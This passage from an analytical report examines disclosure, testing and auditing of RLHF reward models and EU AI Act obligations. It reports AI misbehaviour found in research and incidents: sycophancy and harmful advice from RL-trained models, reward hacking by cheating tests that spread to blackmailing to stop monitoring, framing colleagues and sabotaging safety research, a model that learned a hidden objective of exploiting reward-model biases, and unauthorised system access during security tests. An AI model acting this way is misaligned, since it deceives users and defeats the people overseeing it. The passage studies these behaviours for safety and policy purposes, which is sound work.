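*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) offers a theorem on this. It compares a reward model trained under a fairness constraint with one trained on the same data without it. If two teams train the same starting policy against them with the same $\beta$, the policy from the constrained reward model violates fairness no more than the other, plus a small slack:

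$$\Delta(\pi^{\text{fair}}) \le \Delta(\pi^{\text{plain}}) + \varepsilon$$

The result is useful to a developer who releases both versions, but it only compares them, so both policies could still be unfair. It also means little unless the slack is small. Reward model G penalised flattery on average and still produced it, so a better average score does not necessarily carry over to a policy under strong optimization.

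A claim of fairness needs a separate result for each group and topic, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) turns existing tests of social bias into preference pairs. Leading reward models favoured the response that goes against the stereotype for race and religion, but the stereotypical one for gender and profession, so the average was close to zero. The study concludes that benchmark quality is not enough to establish social alignment. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also found that reward models can systematically favour harmful stereotypes.

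### The same kind of reward can have opposite effects

Even a complete description of the reward would not fully determine how safe the trained model is. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. The reward was another language model's prediction of how satisfied each user would be. Half the users would reward bad advice or flattery, and the other half wanted sound answers. In one exchange, an aspiring fashion model asks about smoking to stay thin, and the trained language model replies that it would be foolish not to try.

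The researchers tested each policy in three settings: a life coach who talks with users about personal problems, a general assistant that gives advice, and political discussion. They measured how much worse each policy behaved towards users who would reward it for doing so. Larger models behaved better as life coaches, with a Spearman correlation of −0.84 between size and harm, but worse as general assistants (0.81) and in political discussion (0.72).

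Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether seven safety benchmarks, run on the language models before training, predicted the harm. Most did not. Scores on a jailbreak test, for example, had correlations with harm between −0.09 and 0.21. For the general assistant, models that scored as less sycophantic before training did less harm afterwards (−0.87). This correlation was weaker in political discussion (−0.57) and reversed for the life coach (0.31). Testing a model for sycophancy before training can therefore be informative, but it doesn't replace testing the model after training.

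### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how such a problem can get past ordinary tests. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and started withdrawing the update the next day.

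OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert's 2023 warning that companies would train on users' reactions was therefore at least partly right.

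Shapira's condition helps explain how this can happen. Under weak optimization, the covariance of a combined reward with agreement is the weighted sum of the covariances of its parts. Suppose the covariance with agreement is −0.10 for the primary signal and +0.15 for user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.05 and agreement falls. With equal weights, it is +0.025 and agreement rises. Only the weights differ, so testing each signal separately would give the same results in both cases.

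| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of capability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

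OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval was a poor check because it was close to what the new reward signal measured. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an early assessment, and it reported no experiment that repeated the training without the new signal. It is clearer that the release process lacked a sycophancy test than what exactly caused the sycophancy. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch.

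Safety results for a reward model alone stop applying once a team reusing it combines it with other signals, such as a length penalty or user ratings.

### When reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour

The reward directly encourages flattery. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a less obvious risk after training language models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research, none of which the tasks had rewarded. This spread to other behaviours largely stopped when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

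Jose and Stastny reproduced both effects in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a program could pass only by cheating, for instance by exiting before the tests ran. The prompt hinted at how to cheat. Afterwards they tested the model in simulated situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced and another where it could frame a colleague. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat, or in cheating models with an inoculation prompt. Another team's replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so the evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence that misbehaviour rises with cheating.

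Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed more approval of cheating than before on every test of its beliefs. But these answers poorly predicted its behaviour after reinforcement learning, when it misbehaved more than the models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 against their 0.25 to 0.36.

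These findings concern flawed training tasks more than published reward models. The cheating was explicit, and the model had been told how to do it. A policy that learns to write longer answers because a reward model scores them higher may never represent this as cheating, and these experiments don't show whether this kind of exploitation spreads in the same way. This is worth testing because OpenAI reported in 2026 that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, and the grader can be a reward model.

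### What a release can claim

A developer can support claims about how a reward model scores particular texts by testing the reward model alone. To support claims about how a language model trained with it behaves, the developer needs to train one and test it, and the results apply only to the training set-up used.

| Claim | Evidence from the reward model | Tests needed on the policy |
|---|---|---|
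| It prefers refusals to harmful help | Accuracy on harmful requests, with harmless ones that sound alarming reported separately | None for this claim |
| It doesn't favour agreement with false beliefs | Average gap and top-scoring responses, on named prompts and language models | None for this claim |
| It scores groups of people alike | A separate result for each group and topic | None for this claim |
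| Policies trained with it refuse harmful requests | Suggestive only | Harmful and harmless requests, before and after training |
| Policies trained with it flatter less | A forecast for a known policy under weak optimization | Prompts with false beliefs and requests for personal advice, before and after training |
| Policies trained with it treat people fairly | Suggestive only | The same requests with the group changed |
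| Policies trained with it don't deceive or sabotage | None | Simulated tasks with opportunities to do so, and monitoring in use |

A developer who makes one of the last four claims should state the starting policy, the training prompts, the value of $\beta$ or N, and any other reward signals. The number of tests also limits how strong the claim can be. If a policy helps with none of 300 harmful requests, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often it would help with similar requests is still about 1%.

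Tests on the policy can miss serious problems too. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It found that its pre-release audits had not shown how severe the misbehaviour would be.

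## Who could require and verify disclosure, and what would it cost?

Researchers have proposed documentation standards for machine-learning models since at least 2019, and parts of the European Union's AI Act have required documentation since August 2025. Most of these standards are meant for language models or whole systems, so they only partly fit reward models.

### Three proposals

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a card stating a model's intended use, data and limitations, with results broken down by group and condition. Model cards have spread further than the other two proposals, partly because Hugging Face shows one on each model's page. But developers can leave most of a card empty, as the seven releases described earlier show. The original template also has no entry for what happens when someone trains another model to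 raise the score a reward model gives it.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a document that developers keep revising. It covers a whole system that learns from feedback, such as a chatbot, and has six sections: system details, the intent of the optimization, the people and institutions affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Several of its questions apply directly to reward models:

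- Which measures are part of the reward, and which does the developer only monitor?
- What reward hacking has already occurred in this field, and how does the system avoid it?
- If the reward combines several terms, how did the developer choose their weights?
- When will the developer next review the report, and what events would trigger an earlier review?

The last section also has a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference from other documentation. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, a changelog would have recorded that OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings, along with its weight. That entry would have given reviewers a reason to test for flattery, though it wouldn't have revealed the flattery itself.

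A living document can be useful even though a published reward model's weights don't change, because people may still learn new things about the model. For example, a rule requiring updates after new discoveries would have covered the benchmark overlap that is missing from LxzGordon's URM card.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller, but did not test whether the reports improve anyone's decisions. The project's website, Reward Reports, links to a template and a repository but lists no company that has adopted the template. This is weak evidence of low uptake, since a company could use the template without telling the project's team.

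The third proposal is specific to RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list what companies should disclose when they use RLHF for high-stakes applications:

- **Human feedback:** how the company selected and trained annotators, how it chose the examples they judged, what form their feedback took, and how consistent they were. The list also includes the pretraining data, because it can introduce biases.
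- **Reward model:** the loss function, how it treats disagreement between annotators, and evaluation results, including deliberate attempts to make the model fail.
- **Policy:** evaluation results, including tests for risky abilities such as deceiving people.
- **Safety measures:** audits, expected failures, and plans for monitoring and correcting problems.

Some companies had published some of this information before the list existed. OpenAI reported in a 2022 paper, which Casper and colleagues cite, that roughly half of its annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and that it had selected annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference paper covers most of the items on human feedback, while the seven model cards cover few of them.

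A regulator can also demand such information. Casper and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI similar questions in an investigation, but only after problems with ChatGPT had appeared.

### What the EU AI Act asks, and who sees the answers

The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, to document the models' training methods, data, main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For a language model trained with RLHF, a full answer to the last item would describe the reward model. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, must also give details of their evaluations and, where applicable, of adversarial testing and alignment training.

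A provider can satisfy the wording by disclosing very little. Many companies follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for showing that they comply. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* recommends 400 words for describing the entire training process. Its sample answer has one sentence on preference training, which says that the developer trained the model on human preferences to align it with human values and make it more useful. The sentence doesn't mention a reward model. Another entry, with a recommended length of 300 words, covers how the provider obtained its data, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data".

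Who can read these answers depends on the item. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, gives the general rules, and the Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum for companies that build products on the model.

| Information | AI Office and national authorities | Companies building on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model is designed to optimise for | On request | Not required | Not required |
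| How the provider annotated its data | On request | Not required | Not required |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated it | On request | Required | A summary of the training content |
| Evaluation results | On request | Only what they need to understand capabilities and limitations | Not required |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, must keep the documents confidential, including any trade secrets in them. *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, by the Open Data Institute (ODI), criticises the Code because signatories don't have to publish their documentation.

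The public summary is unlikely to fill the gap. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* suggests listing the main data collections and describing other sources in narrative form. Preference data is tiny compared with pretraining data. At four characters per token, the responses in HelpSteer3-Preference come to about 34 million tokens, while the datasets listed for NVIDIA's 2026 GenRM hold 14.8 trillion. A provider could reasonably leave preference data off the list of main collections.

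The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that its documentation meets the Act. None of the developers of the seven reward models is on the list.

Companies don't make up for this with voluntary disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers out of 100 on what they publish. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. An overall score doesn't show how much of the missing information concerns preference data. The index also scores companies on their flagship models, so a company could score well and still release a poorly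 documented reward model.

### Does a reward model count as general-purpose?

A reward model that only returns a score probably doesn't count as a general-purpose AI model under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The developer must have used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train the model, and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A scalar reward model doesn't meet the second requirement.

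The test is only indicative, and a model that fails it can still count if it is unusually general. None of the Commission's examples is a reward model. The closest are models for narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, and the guidelines exclude these models even when they pass both parts of the test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

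A generative reward model writes text, so it could pass both parts. Whether it counts would then depend on whether it can still do many tasks well or can only judge responses.

Even then, most developers would escape the duties because they start from another company's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Skywork's 8B V2 model falls far below that threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Meta used about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 15 trillion tokens. If each of Skywork's 26 million pairs has 2,000 tokens, one pass over them takes about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 0.3% of what Meta used. Skywork would have needed about 2.5 billion pairs to cross the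 threshold. A developer who did cross it would have to document only the changes and the new training data, but for a reward model that is the most useful information.

Providers who release a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from preparing the documents for authorities and for companies building on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, so a licence that bars certain uses, as Skywork's 2024 licence does, might not qualify.

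The Act therefore applies to reward models mainly through the language models that companies train with them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties, but someone who downloads a reward model gains almost nothing from those duties. A rule for released reward models would have to come from elsewhere, such as the sites that host them, research funders or large customers.

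### Contracts, computing and tuning to the test

Developers who buy preference data may have signed a contract that forbids them to publish it. This is a good reason to withhold the preference pairs, but a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as the number of annotators or the share of pairs in each language, which reveal little that a competitor could train on. NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference after buying annotation from two vendors, so some contracts do allow full publication. Changing an existing contract may cost money, so a new requirement would be easier to apply to data that developers buy in the future. If even the totals are confidential, a developer could show them to an auditor, as Casper and colleagues suggest for sensitive details of safety measures.

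Testing a reward model under optimization costs more than filling in a form, and the human judges may be the most expensive part. The earlier example robustness statement has five results, each based on 300 prompts with three judges per pair. That makes 4,500 judgements, or $4,500 to $45,000 at $1 to $10 each. Computing can be cheaper. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training of an 8B reward model took 672 GPU-hours, about $2,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. Language models could replace the human judges for less than a cent per judgement, but their verdicts can differ greatly from people's.

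A company that has spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on preference data can afford these tests. The single developer of EvalForge's model, with one consumer graphics card, probably can't. Annex XI already addresses this problem by requiring information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A similar rule for reward models could require every developer to disclose the base model, data sources and known failures, and require training runs only from those who recommend their model for RLHF. When developers skip the runs, many users will pay for similar ones themselves. Published runs wouldn't remove that cost completely, because the results depend on the policy being trained.

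A third worry is that developers will train their models to pass the tests they have to report. They could, for example, add the published hedging questions to their preference data. The usual defence is to publish the method and some examples, but have someone else write new questions for each check. If a developer reports a length gap of −2 points on 500 public questions and a tester finds −10 on 500 new ones, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

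Training against a test can improve a reward model, for example if the penalty for hedging also disappears on new questions. But the bias may instead move to a feature the test doesn't measure, as in Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, so a fixed list of required tests would become less informative over time.

### Giving away exploits

A detailed account of a reward model's failures could help people who want to exploit them. If a company uses a reward model to rank submissions or filter web pages, a spammer could use a published string of nonsense that the model scores highly. But when the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can search for such a string, so keeping it secret mainly harms users who lack the computing power to run the search.

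Secrecy also gives a developer less time to fix a fault in an open reward model than in a hosted service. When OpenAI found that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it could restore the earlier version for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI can't recall from the people who have downloaded it. The developer of a faulty open reward model can publish a corrected version, but users of the old one will replace it only if they learn about the fault.

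Language models might learn from the disclosure too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited biases left out of this training, which it had encountered only in the documents. It had apparently learned a general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

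This matters for disclosure because developers train later language models on web text that includes model cards and papers. A policy trained on a description of a reward model's weakness wouldn't have to discover the weakness by trial and error, and might try exploits that an ordinary starting policy would almost never produce.

But the researchers designed the experiment to produce this effect. They trained the model on many documents about the biases and then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. A few model cards among trillions of tokens would have a much weaker influence, and the study doesn't show that training on such documents is enough by itself to make a model exploit a bias. Exploits also rarely carry over from one reward model to another, so an exploit should matter mainly to teams that train with that reward model. And papers on length bias, sycophancy and high-scoring gibberish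 are already public.

A reasonable compromise is to publish what kind of failure occurs, how often, and how the developer found it, and to give the exact high-scoring texts only to researchers who ask for them. The developer can also put a distinctive marker string on the page so that companies can filter the page out of their training data, though this works only if they look for the marker.

### Four ways to check a claim

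Most information on a model card is self-reported. For some facts, such as the annotators' instructions, users usually have no other source. Self-reporting costs little and can be candid, as EvalForge's card shows. But a developer can also choose the most flattering run or benchmark to report, and readers would have no way of knowing.

Test code that others can rerun is a much better check on how the scores behave. Anyone can repeat a test of length, hedging or reward variance if the weights are public and the release includes the prompts, the altered responses and the scoring script as well as the result. If a commercial language model acted as the judge, the developer should also publish its verdicts, since the company that owns it may withdraw that version. Rerunning the code can't confirm where the preference data came from. Outsiders also can't rerun it on a private reward model unless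 the company offers the kind of access to scores that Lambert asked for in 2023.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face could require certain fields before it lists a model as a reward model. This would reach small developers whom the AI Act doesn't affect. The reusers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey favoured a mandatory template. A site can easily check that a field contains text, but not that the text is true or useful, so NVIDIA's one-word entry "Human" would pass. The site could also run a standard test itself and publish every reward model's score spread on the same text. Scoring 5,000 stored responses of 1,000 tokens each with an 8B model takes only a few minutes on one modern GPU.

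Outside auditors can check what the other methods can't, but they need enough access. Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find out what was wrong with their model, without revealing how it was trained. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, failed.

Newer tools may help auditors who have less access. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a fine-tuned language model with the model it came from. For each position in a collection of ordinary text, they compute how much the fine-tuning raised the score (logit) of every possible next token $v$:

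$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Kocher and colleagues then count which tokens most often appear among the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may show an increase for "cake" even in unrelated text. On models with deliberately added biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases without any information about what they were. An auditor could use this method to compare a policy before and after RLHF, but couldn't apply it directly to a scalar reward model, which doesn't predict tokens. Because the method missed about two-thirds of the known biases, finding none in a policy would not be strong evidence that it has none.

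| Claim | Self-report | Rerunnable code | Hosting site | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who labelled the data | Usually the only source | Can't check | Can check that the field is filled in | Can check against records and contracts |
| Effect of length or hedging on an open model's scores | Easy to select favourable results | Anyone can check | Can run a standard test | Can use new questions |
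| Behaviour of policies trained with it | Easy to select favourable runs | Possible but expensive | Too expensive for every upload | Practical for a few important models |
| Behaviour of a private reward model | The only public source | Needs access to scores | Can't check | Needs access from the company |

An auditor can check a random sample of the labels. Suppose a developer says that people wrote all the labels, but a language model wrote 10% of them. If the auditor picks 50 labels at random and asks for the annotator's code, the time of the judgement and the payment record for each, there is a 99.5% chance that the sample includes at least one machine-written label. The auditor could not tell from these records whether a paid annotator had quietly asked a chatbot for the answer, which Casper and colleagues described in 2023 as an increasingly common practice among online workers. To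 detect that, the vendor would have to monitor how annotators work, or the auditor would need some of the pairs judged again under supervision.
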